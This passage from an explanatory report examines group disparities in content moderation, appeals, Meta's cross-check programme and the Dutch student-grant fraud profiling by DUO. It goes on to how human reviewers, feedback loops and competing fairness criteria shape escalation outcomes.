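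### Reclaimed slurs

The writer's identity matters most when members of a community use a slur for themselves with affection or pride. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general-purpose language models, four systems built for moderation, and Perspective, which Jigsaw is retiring. They used an existing collection of 300 English posts, 100 each for the n-word, a homophobic slur and a sexist slur. At least five people from the relevant community had judged whether each post used the word in a reclaimed or a derogatory sense.

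They measured agreement with the community's majority view using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a model and the community agree on 60% of posts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.2. Across all three slurs, the models' kappa scores were between −0.10 and 0.30. Agreement was highest for the sexist slur and lowest for the n-word, where nearly every score was negative and the best was 0.04. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so labeling every post "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only two models did better, and only when their instructions included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use.

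The moderation system WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its developers built it to screen requests to chatbots, so this result is weak evidence of how it performs in normal use. The general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and three open models with seven to nine billion parameters, were also fairly weak by the standards of late 2026. Newer models may do better, but confirming that would require testing them on this kind of speech.

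The models also scored low because their basic instructions didn't say that each post's author belonged to the group, which the community members had been told to assume. When Chance and Chang added this assumption, along with the definitions, some models improved and two got worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved mainly because it became more lenient towards all posts, including some derogatory ones.

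A moderation system usually has the same problem as the models did, since a short post rarely states its author's race or sexuality. The author could supply that context in an appeal, but most appeal systems give users no space to explain themselves, according to earlier research discussed in *AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2024). A human reviewer who sees only the text may therefore repeat the software's mistake.

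### Whose posts and accounts disappear

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues, in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences*, asked 909 American adults whether a platform had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. Among transgender respondents, 46% had lost content, compared with 26% of cisgender respondents. So had 34% of conservatives and 25% of political moderates. The difference in lost content between Black and white respondents was not statistically significant, but 16% of Black respondents had lost an account, compared with 10% of white respondents. Conservatives and transgender people also lost accounts more often.

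These are rates per person, so a group whose members post more tends to report more removals even if the platform treats every post alike. The question also covers any removal the user disagreed with, whether or not the post broke the rules.

Haimson and colleagues analysed longer answers from 207 transgender, Black or conservative people to find out what the platforms had removed. Of the 66 transgender respondents, 14 had lost content that a platform treated as adult, although the content apparently followed the rules. One had posted a selfie on Tumblr with their chest taped, which the site allowed, and another had lost videos of their cats. Of the 100 Black respondents, 11 had lost posts about racism or racial justice, compared with one of the 70 conservatives.

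Many of the removals that conservatives reported did break the rules. Fourteen conservatives had lost posts that were clearly false, often about Covid-19, and ten had lost prohibited nudity or other adult content. One man received a 30-day ban after writing that he hated LGBT people. A higher removal rate therefore can't establish bias on its own. The same caution applies less strongly to the other two groups, since eleven Black respondents had also posted adult content that broke the rules.

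Haimson and colleagues couldn't see the posts, so they compared people's descriptions with the platforms' published rules. They deliberately oversampled minorities and conservatives. They disclosed that all four of them were politically liberal and none was Black, which matters because they had to decide which removals were justified. They also didn't separate software's decisions from people's, and in about a fifth of cases respondents thought a volunteer moderator or another user with special powers had removed the content.

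The platforms could produce much better figures. Haimson and colleagues cite press reports that in 2019 Facebook's own researchers studied a proposed system for automatically disabling Instagram accounts and found that Black users were 50% more likely than white users to lose their accounts. Managers reportedly stopped the research, and the company later introduced a similar set of rules without testing it for racial bias.

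### Who appeals, and who gets an answer

Much less is known about what happens after a removal. For *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice*, Are (2024) interviewed people who had lost posts or accounts on Instagram and TikTok, including transgender users, sex workers, activists and sex educators. They described the appeals process as opaque and unfair, and Are compares the platforms' software to a police officer, jury and judge in one. Are found that transgender users and sex workers in particular faced serious barriers to getting their accounts back.

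If people expect software to reject their appeal, many won't bother to file one. The interviews make this plausible, but they can't show how often it happens or whether other users give up just as readily.

An experiment on Reddit measured how many people drop out when an appeal takes more effort. The volunteer moderators of r/pics, a photo community with more than 29 million members, wanted to spend less time on hopeless or abusive appeals. For four months in 2022, Atreja and colleagues randomly assigned each person who appealed a ban to one of two procedures. In the control group, the appeal went straight to the moderators. In the other group, a bot sent the person a questionnaire and hid the appeal until they completed it.

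| | Normal procedure | Questionnaire |
|---|---:|---:|
| Appeals filed | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals moderators could see | 438 | 131 |
| Appeals moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Bans lifted | 48 | 42 |

The questionnaire took a median of just under five minutes, and 70% of people never finished it. Moderators read far fewer appeals but lifted almost as many bans as before. They also answered 80% of the appeals they saw, compared with 60%, so people who finished the questionnaire were less likely to get no reply.

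Atreja and colleagues conclude that the extra effort mostly discouraged people with weak or insincere appeals. Some evidence supports this. Only five of the 57 people who had written abusive appeals completed the questionnaire, and people whose first message resembled successful past appeals were more likely to finish. But 259 of the 385 people whose appeals were not abusive also dropped out. The model measured resemblance by wording, so its scores may partly reflect how well people write English.

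Moderators lifted 48 bans (11.0%) under the normal procedure and 42 (9.5%) with the questionnaire. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a large drop. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from roughly 5.5 percentage points fewer to 2.5 points more. At the lower end, the questionnaire would have halved the share of bans lifted.

The questionnaire may also have affected some groups more than others. Atreja and colleagues collected no demographic data, but they acknowledge that people whose first language isn't English may have found it harder. It asked people to describe the rule that led to their ban and how they might behave differently in future. Those questions suit someone who broke a rule and regrets it, but could be awkward for someone who did nothing wrong and was misunderstood by a moderator.

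The experiment provides a rare measurement of the share of appeals that reach a person, but only for all users together. Apparently no one has published that share by demographic group for any major platform. Published evidence on appeal and reinstatement rates is also poor, consisting mostly of interviews or overall totals. Díaz and Hecht-Felella (2021), in *Double Standards in Social Media Content Moderation*, argued that platforms remove too much speech by minorities and protect them too little from abuse. Their evidence came largely from individual complaints, journalism and research by campaign groups, because the platforms controlled the data.

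Platforms often can't compare review rates by race or transgender status because they don't have this information about their users, and many users wouldn't want them to. They could still invite a random sample of users whose posts were removed to answer a confidential survey, then link the answers to the outcome of any appeal. They generally know the language of each post, so they could publish review rates by language without a survey.

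### Appeals outside the platform

The Digital Services Act requires human involvement in platforms' own complaints procedures and lets people in the European Union take disputes to an independent body. One such body, the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, among others, and is free for users. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers more than 24,000 disputes received between April 2025 and March 2026, of which about 12,400 were eligible.

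When its staff could see the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. They often couldn't see it, because they depend on the platform to send it.

| What the user complained about | Eligible disputes | Reviewed with the content | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Platform removed a post | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left a harmful post up | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% |
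| Platform suspended an account | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Appeals Centre Europe had properly reviewed less than 3% of the eligible disputes over suspended accounts by the end of March. In most of the others, the platform didn't provide the post that had led to the suspension, so the centre issued a "default decision" in the user's favour. Such decisions made up 72% of the total. Users may gain nothing from them, since platforms don't have to follow even a fully reasoned decision. According to Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*, the platforms often blame "operational limitations" for the missing evidence.

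People are more likely to pursue a dispute when they think they have a good case, so an overturn rate of 52% doesn't mean that platforms are wrong about half the posts they remove. The 35% figure for suspensions is even harder to interpret, because platforms may have found it easier to supply evidence in cases where they were right.

Reviewers at Appeals Centre Europe overturned 48% of the removals for nudity or sexual content that they examined and 45% of those for hate speech. Transgender people and Black people have complained of wrongful removals under these kinds of rules, but the centre doesn't publish results by users' race, gender or any similar characteristic. In one successful case, Facebook had removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the nipples were blurred, as the rules required. The photographer submitted the dispute in December 2025, and Meta, which owns Facebook,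 restored the photo the following March.

Some groups can probably use this system much more easily than others. Users have to fill in the form in one of seven languages, which include Polish and Dutch but not Romanian, Greek or Hungarian. They also have to know the body exists, and it complains that platforms don't tell them clearly. Belgium had the most eligible disputes per head, which may reflect awareness of the body as much as the quality of moderation there.

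Organisations can help people overcome some of these obstacles. Three organisations from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium submitted more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes over hate speech left online, and won 68% of those they submitted. Most of the Slovak group's cases concerned posts in Slovak that the platforms' filters had missed or nobody had assessed. A minority with an active organisation can therefore get far more cases reviewed than one whose members each have to complain alone.

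However, winning an appeal often made no difference. Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful of these cases in which the platform had acted on its decision. For disputes taken outside the platform, the chain needs a fifth rate, the share of successful appeals in which the platform carries out the decision. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't receive consistent data on that rate either.

### Human review before removal

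Some users don't have to appeal, because Meta gives them human review before it removes anything. The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, describes how this worked in 2021 and 2022 in its *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights* reports that the Board began looking into cross-check after the whistleblower Frances Haugen disclosed internal documents showing that the programme covered millions of accounts.

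Meta had a reasonable motive for some kind of extra check. It was trying to enforce its rules on about 100 million pieces of content a day, so even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day. But it guaranteed human review only to accounts on its lists, which included governments, news organisations, celebrities and companies that advertised with Meta. When deciding whom to list, Meta considered, among other things, how senior an executive would have to get involved if it made a mistake.

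Under Meta's cross-check system, if software or a moderator found that a post from a listed account broke the rules, the post stayed up during review. A regional team reviewed it first. If that team agreed, the post went to a more specialised team, which could consider the context and make exceptions for newsworthy content. Difficult cases could go to lawyers and policy staff, and finally to the company's leadership. A post could go through five reviews before Meta removed it, and any reviewer who found it acceptable could end the process. Only about one in 10,000 pieces of content that Meta had identified as breaking its rules reached the specialised team through cross-check.

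Meta also had a second queue for everyone else. An algorithm chose which posts facing removal went into it, based on factors such as the likelihood of a mistake and how many people would see the post. The regional teams had to deal with the listed accounts first and often ran out of time. If nobody reached a post within two to four days, Meta removed it without the extra review.

Reviewers found that 70% to 80% of the posts they reached in this second queue were within the rules. Many of the posts that timed out were therefore probably legitimate too, though the proportion may have been lower because the algorithm put the most doubtful removals first. For listed accounts, the share of posts found to be within the rules varied between 30% and 90% over the year. At times, Meta guaranteed review to accounts whose flagged posts mostly broke the rules while it removed other people's posts because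 it had no reviewers left.

This privilege also hurt other users because it delayed the removal of harmful posts. Decisions about listed accounts took more than five days on average, and about 12 days in the United States. The longest took 222 days. Meta told the Oversight Board that posts get most of their views when they are new, so harmful posts by famous people had usually reached most of their audience before Meta acted. Newspapers reported that a football star posted intimate images of another person without consent, and users viewed them 56 million times before Meta took them down. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog.

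Because early views matter, a slow appeal also helps an ordinary user less. Appeals Centre Europe took an average of 65 days to issue a decision. By then, a reinstated post about a protest or an election may have no audience left. A listed account avoided this problem because its post stayed visible throughout the review.

Cross-check could have helped groups that suffer from wrongful removals, because one of its categories was for accounts on which Meta had enforced its rules too strictly in the past. The Board wanted Meta to also give priority to people whose speech matters for human rights, such as journalists and activists, and to review their posts separately from those of business partners. It also recommended letting users apply for a place on the lists.

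Meta agreed to separate the two kinds of account where possible and to explore letting outside organisations nominate people. It refused to accept applications from the public because it thought bad actors would exploit them and the volume would be unmanageable. Those concerns are legitimate, but the refusal leaves users dependent on contacts inside Meta or in an organisation that Meta consults. In April 2024, Meta renamed the review of listed accounts "Secondary Sensitive Entity Review".

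## Whether the human step corrects the disparity or enlarges it

Meta's reviewers could keep a legitimate post up before the company removed it. Dutch officials could likewise have corrected for a crude fraud score, but they made its ethnic disparity much larger. From 2012 to June 2023, the Education Executive Agency (DUO), which pays student grants in the Netherlands, scored every student who claimed to live away from home, and its staff then chose whom to visit. Statistics Netherlands later supplied figures on the students' origins, which let auditors measure the disparity at each stage.

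### From a risk score to a home visit

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant. In 2024, the difference was about €206 a month on vocational courses and €165 in higher education. Some students claim the larger grant while still living at home. According to Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) ("Preventing Bias"), an audit that DUO commissioned, the agency estimated the risk of this with a formula:

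risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depended on the type of education, R₂ on the student's age and distance from their parents, and R₃ on the student's age when they left home and when they moved to their current address. R₁ was 1.2 for the lowest vocational courses and 0.8 for research universities, so a student on one of those courses scored 50% higher than an otherwise identical university student.

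The formula didn't use ethnicity or nationality, but its inputs were proxies for them. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) reports that 63.3% of grant recipients on the lowest vocational courses had a non-European migration background (the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe), compared with 13.2% at research universities. Students with this background also tended to live closer to their parents. Their higher average age worked in their favour, because the formula gave younger students higher scores, but it didn't cancel out the effect of the other two inputs.

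DUO staff then worked through each region's list, roughly from highest score to lowest, and picked students by hand. Outside inspectors made the visits. The table follows everyone who was receiving the larger grant in February 2014. Its last column compares students with a non-European background to students of Dutch origin.

| Stage | Students | Non-European background | Relative likelihood |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
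| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% | 1.0 |
| Scored as high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% | 2.0 |
| Picked by hand and visited | 2,810 | 63.2% | 6.2 |
| Visited and cleared | 1,570 | 45.5% | 3.0 |
| Visited and found to be misusing the grant | 1,240 | 86.3% | – |

About 3.3% of recipients with a non-European background got a visit, compared with 0.5% of those of Dutch origin. Recipients with a non-European background were also three times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

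### How much the officials added

The ratio of 6.2 combines the effects of the score and the hand selection. To separate them, suppose that staff had picked as many students from each risk group (high, low and unknown) as they did, but at random within each group. About 32% of the selected students would then have had a non-European background, instead of the actual 63%. Students with a non-European background would have been 1.7 times as likely to be selected as all other recipients, instead of about six times.

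(This calculation uses Algorithm Audit's counts of selected students by risk group, which add up to 3,180, not 2,810. The other 370 were probably students whom staff selected but inspectors never managed to visit. The first audit's success rate fits this explanation: it reports that 38.9% of checks found misuse, and 1,240 is 39% of 3,180.)

Staff started at the top of each list, so differences in score within the high-risk group could explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Even in the highest risk category, only 43.5% of students had a non-European background, compared with 73.9% of the high-risk students staff selected.

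The results for 2019 were similar. By then, most recipients were vocational students, because the government had replaced grants with loans in higher education. Students with a non-European background were scored as high risk at 0.9 times the rate of students of Dutch origin, but staff were still 3.6 times as likely to select them. Their high-risk rate was lower partly because the formula gave no risk category to students whose parents' address was unknown, which included many students born outside Europe.

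### Why hand selection widened the gap

Algorithm Audit found no evidence of prejudice in individual officials and named DUO's work instructions as a possible cause. DUO instructed staff to look for students who, for example, were registered close to their parents or in a home with little space per resident. The formula already included distance, so distance counted twice. In 2014, students in the same postcode area as their parents had risk scores 3.7 times the average, but were 8.3 times as likely as the average student to get a visit. For students who lived up to a kilometre away, the figures were 3.0 and 6.8.

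The instructions also required staff to leave out certain groups, including couples and students in student houses. DUO excluded student houses because a 2013 check of 366 students living in them in the city of Groningen had found little misuse and run into practical and legal difficulties. But NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) reports that students with a migration background were less likely to live in a student house. DUO's contracts with inspectors fixed the number of visits in each region, so exempting one kind of housing shifted visits to students in other housing.

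The lack of evidence of prejudice is weak reassurance. Algorithm Audit had only totals for groups of students, which can't show why an official picked one person over another, and the lists staff worked from showed each student's name. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* quotes a separate investigation by the consultancy PwC, which found that in 2010 staff were already known to select mainly vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name". That was two years before DUO started using the formula, so it doesn't establish what staff were doing in 2014. But the agency had a warning, and PwC found that DUO neither investigated further nor changed the model.

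### What the hit rates can't show

The hit rates seem to support the officials. Of the 1,240 students DUO found to be misusing the grant, about 1,070 had a non-European background, as did about 714 of the 1,570 it cleared. DUO therefore found misuse in about 60% of its visits to students with a non-European background (1,070 of 1,784) and about 17% of its visits to all other students (170 of 1,026). A defender of DUO could argue that it should have visited even more students with a non-European background.

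Algorithm Audit does not treat these figures as evidence of a difference in fraud, because staff did not choose students at random and chose differently in the two groups. About 88% of the selected students with a non-European background came from the high-risk group, compared with 54% of the others. The 60% and 17% therefore come from samples with different shares of high-risk students, and neither is an estimate of how common misuse was among all students of that background.

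The visits also uncovered only a small part of the misuse. When DUO checked a random sample of 387 recipients in 2014, it found misuse in 3.6% of cases. If that rate held for all recipients, about 9,000 students were misusing the grant, and DUO caught 1,240 of them. If the rate was also the same in both groups, there were about 2,000 misusers with a non-European background, of whom DUO caught 1,070, and about 7,000 others, of whom it caught 170. The data can't show whether the rates were in fact equal. They could have been, but only if DUO was far better at spotting misuse among students with a non-European background.

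The 2014 random sample contained only about 14 cases of misuse, too few to compare groups. If misuse was twice as common among students with a non-European background, at 6% instead of 3%, DUO would have needed around 2,500 random visits, nearly as many visits as the 2014 table contains, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Even a large sample would have relied on the inspectors' judgement, and Algorithm Audit could not test whether the home visits were biased. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* notes that DUO could withdraw a grant or impose a fine without hard evidence, and that a few conversations with neighbours could be enough. If inspectors more readily disbelieved students from some families, the hit rate for those students would rise even if they behaved no differently from others.

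### Objections and reversals

Students could object to DUO's decision, and Algorithm Audit found that the agency upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin. This suggests the objection stage was fair, but it came too late to correct the disparity. In 2014, 85.2% of students who objected had a non-European background, almost the same share as among those found to be misusing the grant. The objection procedure also did nothing for students whom inspectors visited and cleared, because they had no decision to contest.

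Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024) cites journalists' figures for roughly a decade of checks. DUO accused almost 10,000 students, of whom more than 6,000 objected, and one objection in five succeeded. Students also won a quarter of nearly 1,500 court cases. In all, about one accused student in six got the decision changed. According to Amnesty International, the courts apparently did not examine whether the selection was discriminatory until October 2024, when a district court annulled a decision because it was.

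The Minister of Education stopped the profiling in June 2023 and had DUO select students at random. In November 2024, the minister announced that DUO would reverse all the decisions based on the discriminatory system, presumably including some against students who really had been living at home. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of compensation at €61 million. A later section covers the paper's test of a way to find such disparities without data on students' origins.

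### A fair reviewer still passes the disparity on

DUO's staff chose among people the algorithm had flagged. In many other systems, the algorithm makes the choice and the reviewer decides only whether the suspicion is correct. Such a reviewer can be equally accurate for everyone and still leave the disparity in place. For people who have done nothing wrong,

chance of a wrongful refusal = false positive rate × reviewer's error rate

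In the first section's invented table of payment requests, the model flagged 6.3% of genuine requests from group A and 16.8% from group B, and the reviewers made no mistakes. If they had wrongly refused 10% of the genuine requests they saw, they would have refused 0.63% of all genuine requests from group A and 1.68% from group B, which is still a ratio of about 2.7. To remove this disparity, their error rate on genuine requests would have to be about 2.7 times lower for group B than for group A.

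More accurate reviewers harm fewer people. With an error rate of 1%, the refusals would fall to 0.06% and 0.17%. But group B's members would have to wait for a decision and search for documents as often as before.

### A queue full of similar cases

A reviewer's error rate can also depend on which cases the system sends. Pesenti and colleagues tested this on 226 people recruited online. Each person classified 150 galaxy images, all deferred by a model, as "smooth" or "non-smooth". Smooth galaxies made up 10%, 50% or 90% of the images, depending on the participant. Participants did not know the proportions and never learned whether their answers were right.

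People did worse on whichever type of galaxy was more common. They correctly classified 79% of smooth galaxies when these were rare, 72% when they made up half the images, and 62% when they made up 90%. Overall accuracy was 75% with the balanced set and about 65% with either unbalanced set.

Participants seem to have distrusted long runs of the same answer. In the lopsided sets, the more times in a row someone had given one answer, the more likely they were to be wrong when they switched. Psychologists have seen the same habit in students who doubt themselves after answering "C" several times in a row on a multiple-choice test. A fraud reviewer whose referrals are nearly all legitimate might start to mistake some of them for fraud. The most harm would fall on the groups whose members the model most often flags by mistake.

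Whether this happens in a benefits office is unclear, because the participants were not experts and nobody's income depended on their answers. Studies of airport security and breast cancer screening have found the opposite problem, in which people who rarely see a dangerous object or a tumour become more likely to miss one. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the deferred cases may be lopsided, but did not test whether this helps.

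### Reviewers who know the algorithm's verdict

Identity checks often end with a person comparing two photos, and people are not very good at it. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, had Australian passport officers compare photos with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else. They were no more accurate than students, and experience did not help. Some officers did very well, however.

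Reviewers find it harder to correct an algorithm's decision once they have seen it. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some volunteers first saw a label saying that a computer or another person had judged the faces to be the same person or different people. The labels shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale. Volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones just as well, but the labels changed how much similarity they required to call a pair a match.

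A reviewer who knows that the software has rejected a genuine user sets a higher bar for accepting that user than they would have set alone. If the software rejects one group more often, more of that group's genuine members have to clear the higher bar. A panel of three reviewers gives less protection than it seems to if all three have seen the software's verdict.

Hiding a model's prediction from human reviewers can make them more accurate. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2022), people classified wildlife-camera photos that a model had deferred. They were more accurate when they knew the model had deferred the photo but did not see its prediction. DWP's blind referrals, described earlier, follow a similar principle.

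Officials may also believe an algorithm mainly when it confirms a stereotype. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, called this "selective adherence" and tested it in the Netherlands. In an experiment with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow negative advice about someone when it matched a stereotype about that person's ethnic group. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference.

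Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did not find the effect when they repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, although people often cite this research as evidence about officials. The researchers suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then still recent, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. Civil servants may also behave differently when they know researchers are studying them, or may be less prone to the effect than the general public. DUO's records show large disparities in real decisions both before and after the experiments' participants would have first heard of the scandal, but the records can't show whether officials trusted the score more for some students than for others.

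### Judges and lenders who overrule the software

American bail decisions provide evidence from real cases. In many places, a judge deciding whether to release a defendant before trial sees a risk score and a recommendation, and can ignore both.

*If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examines Kentucky, where a 2011 law made release without a cash payment the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for white defendants with similar scores. Part of the gap arose because judges in counties with more white residents followed the default more closely. But individual judges also treated Black and white defendants with similar scores differently.

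Overrides would be justified if judges knew something important that the score left out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether they did. Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers compared judges who received cases more or less at random. Differences between these judges' results therefore reflect their decisions and not their caseloads. The researchers found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random.

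The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They appeared to make better use of information the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to dramatic events. An average for all the judges would have hidden this group. An agency that measured each reviewer's overrides could learn from its best reviewers and limit the discretion of the rest. It would need enough cases per reviewer to distinguish skill from luck.

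Evidence from mortgage lending suggests that human discretion doesn't always add much to a disparity. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2022) compared American lenders' decisions with the recommendations of underwriting software that does not use race. The software approved minority applicants less often, mostly because of differences in credit scores and debt. After accounting for such factors, lenders still refused minority applicants one to two percentage points more often than white applicants. At least some of that remaining gap reflected risks that the lenders could see but the researchers could not. Most of the disparity existed before anyone used discretion, the reverse of what happened at DUO.

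### Reviewers who narrow the gap

The best evidence that reviewers can reduce a disparity comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. When someone telephones to report possible child abuse or neglect, a worker sees an algorithm's risk score and decides whether the county should investigate. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of these decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children it investigated would have been 20%. The workers reduced it to 9%. In interviews, the workers said they looked at the whole situation and made allowances for what the algorithm could not take into account.

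A worker could narrow the gap by ignoring children in danger, so a smaller gap isn't automatically better. The findings on accuracy were more mixed. But there is separate evidence that the workers could recognise bad scores, from a period when a technical fault in the same county caused the system to display incorrect ones. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval.

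The difference between Allegheny County and DUO may come from the information their reviewers added. A call about a child contains specific allegations that a score based on administrative records leaves out. DUO's staff mostly added more facts about students' housing, which correlated with distance and income much as the score did. They had no direct evidence about whether a particular student was living at home until an inspector visited.

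Reviewers' instructions also affect their decisions. In the Duolingo experiment described earlier, reviewers rejected more of the fake alerts once they had clearer guidelines. At DUO, staff could have produced much of the disparity by following their guidelines, without any personal prejudice.

### When findings become training data

A model can learn from uneven checks, as the section on benefit fraud described, so a disparity introduced by reviewers can continue after they are gone. In the example below, two groups of 10,000 people misuse a grant at the same rate, 5%. The agency can make 2,000 checks per round. Its first model treats the groups equally, but officials pick members of group B 1.5 times as often as members of group A. Within each group, they choose at random, and every check is accurate.

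| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| People who misuse the grant | 500 | 500 |
| Round 1: checked | 800 | 1,200 |
| Round 1: misuse found | 40 | 60 |
| Round 2: checked | 615 | 1,385 |
| Round 2: misuse found | 31 | 69 |

After round 1, the agency's records contain 60 cases of misuse in group B and 40 in group A. The agency trains a new model on these records, counting everyone it did not check as genuine. The model estimates that misuse is 1.5 times as common in group B and refers its members 1.5 times as often. Officials then apply their preference again, so members of group B are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times as likely to be checked in round 2. If nothing changes, the ratio will be about 3.4 in round 3 and 5.1 in round 4.

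Suppose the agency retrains its officials after round 1 and they stop favouring either group. The model will still refer group B 1.5 times as often, so checks will again find 60 cases in group B and 40 in group A. The next model will then reproduce the same disparity, though it will no longer grow. If a model instead sent all its checks to the group with the highest apparent rate, the disparity would grow even with perfectly fair officials. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in software that chooses where to send police patrols, which can keep sending officers back to the same neighbourhood regardless of how much crime there really is.

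Officials here chose people at random within each group and found misuse in 5% of their checks on each, so training only on people who were checked would break the loop. When officials pick the people who look most suspicious, as DUO's staff tried to do, the share of checks that find misuse also depends on how well they pick, so the agency needs a separate random sample.

DUO may have built a version of this problem into its formula at the start. It set the weights in 2010 using records of 934 students, and Algorithm Audit found no documentation of how the agency had chosen those students. If they came from checks that already concentrated on students with foreign surnames, the formula would have reproduced that pattern. But the feedback loop described in the table did not continue, because DUO did not update the formula with new cases. It considered revising the formula when the grant system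 changed in 2015 and reviewed it again in 2018, but left it unchanged.

Random selection can't correct wrong findings. Suppose inspectors in the example correctly identify all misuse but also wrongly accuse 5% of the genuine recipients they visit in group B, and none in group A. The recorded hit rate would be 9.75% in group B and 5% in group A, even if the agency chose whom to visit at random. A model trained on those records would rate group B as almost twice as risky, and a standard accuracy test wouldn't reveal the error, because it would compare the model's predictions with the same mistaken findings. To find the error, the agency would also have to check the inspectors' work, for example by having a second person reassess a sample of cases without knowing the original finding.

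## What counts as fair escalation

An agency can't tell whether its escalations are fair until it decides which figures should match across groups, even if it has chosen people at random and rechecked its inspectors' findings. The table lists five options. In it, "innocent" means genuine, eligible or within the rules.

| Criterion | Figure that should be the same in every group |
|---|---|
| Equal escalation rates | escalated cases ÷ all cases |
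| Equal false escalation | escalated innocent people ÷ all innocent people |
| Equal hit rates | escalated cases with a real problem ÷ all escalated cases |
| Equal error after review | wrong final decisions ÷ all cases |
| Equal expected burden | escalation rate × average cost of one escalation |

All five sound reasonable, but a system can rarely satisfy them all at once.

### Two groups with different fraud rates

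Suppose two groups of 10,000 people claim a benefit, and a model flags half the fraud and 5% of innocent people in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent claims | 200 (2%) | 400 (4%) |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Innocent people flagged | 490 | 480 |
| Escalation rate | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| Hit rate | 16.9% | 29.4% |

A critic could call the system unfair to group B, whose members face more reviews, or to group A, where five out of six reviews find nothing. The agency could remove either difference by giving each group its own threshold. The next table shows the effect on innocent people, assuming that the scores of innocent people and fraudsters follow bell curves of equal width.

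| Policy | Innocent people flagged, A | Innocent people flagged, B | Frauds found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original system | 490 (5.0%) | 480 (5.0%) | 300 |
| Equal escalation rates, flagging more of A | 574 (5.9%) | 480 (5.0%) | 306 |
| Equal escalation rates, flagging fewer of B | 490 (5.0%) | 403 (4.2%) | 287 |
| Equal hit rates, flagging fewer of A | 141 (1.4%) | 480 (5.0%) | 259 |
| Equal hit rates, flagging more of B | 490 (5.0%) | 1,423 (14.8%) | 390 |

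Raising group A's escalation rate to match group B's would send 84 more innocent people to review and catch six more frauds. Equalising hit rates would create a much larger gap between the groups in innocent people's chance of review. If the agency did this by flagging fewer members of group A, an innocent member of group B would be about three and a half times as likely to be reviewed as an innocent member of group A. If it instead flagged more members of group B, it would review over 900 more innocent people to bring that group's hit rate down to group A's.

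### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, derived an equation that connects these figures:

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − h) / h × d

Here *p* is the group's fraud rate, *h* is its hit rate and *d* is the share of its fraud that the model catches. If *h* and *d* are the same in both groups, only the first term can differ. It is 0.020 for group A and 0.042 for group B, so the model would have to flag innocent members of group B about twice as often.

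Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, software that scores American defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer answered that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Both claims had merit. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally likely to be right for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

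Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves. In terms of fraud, their three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for fraudsters in both groups, and the same average score for innocent people in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal fraud rates or the model predicts perfectly.

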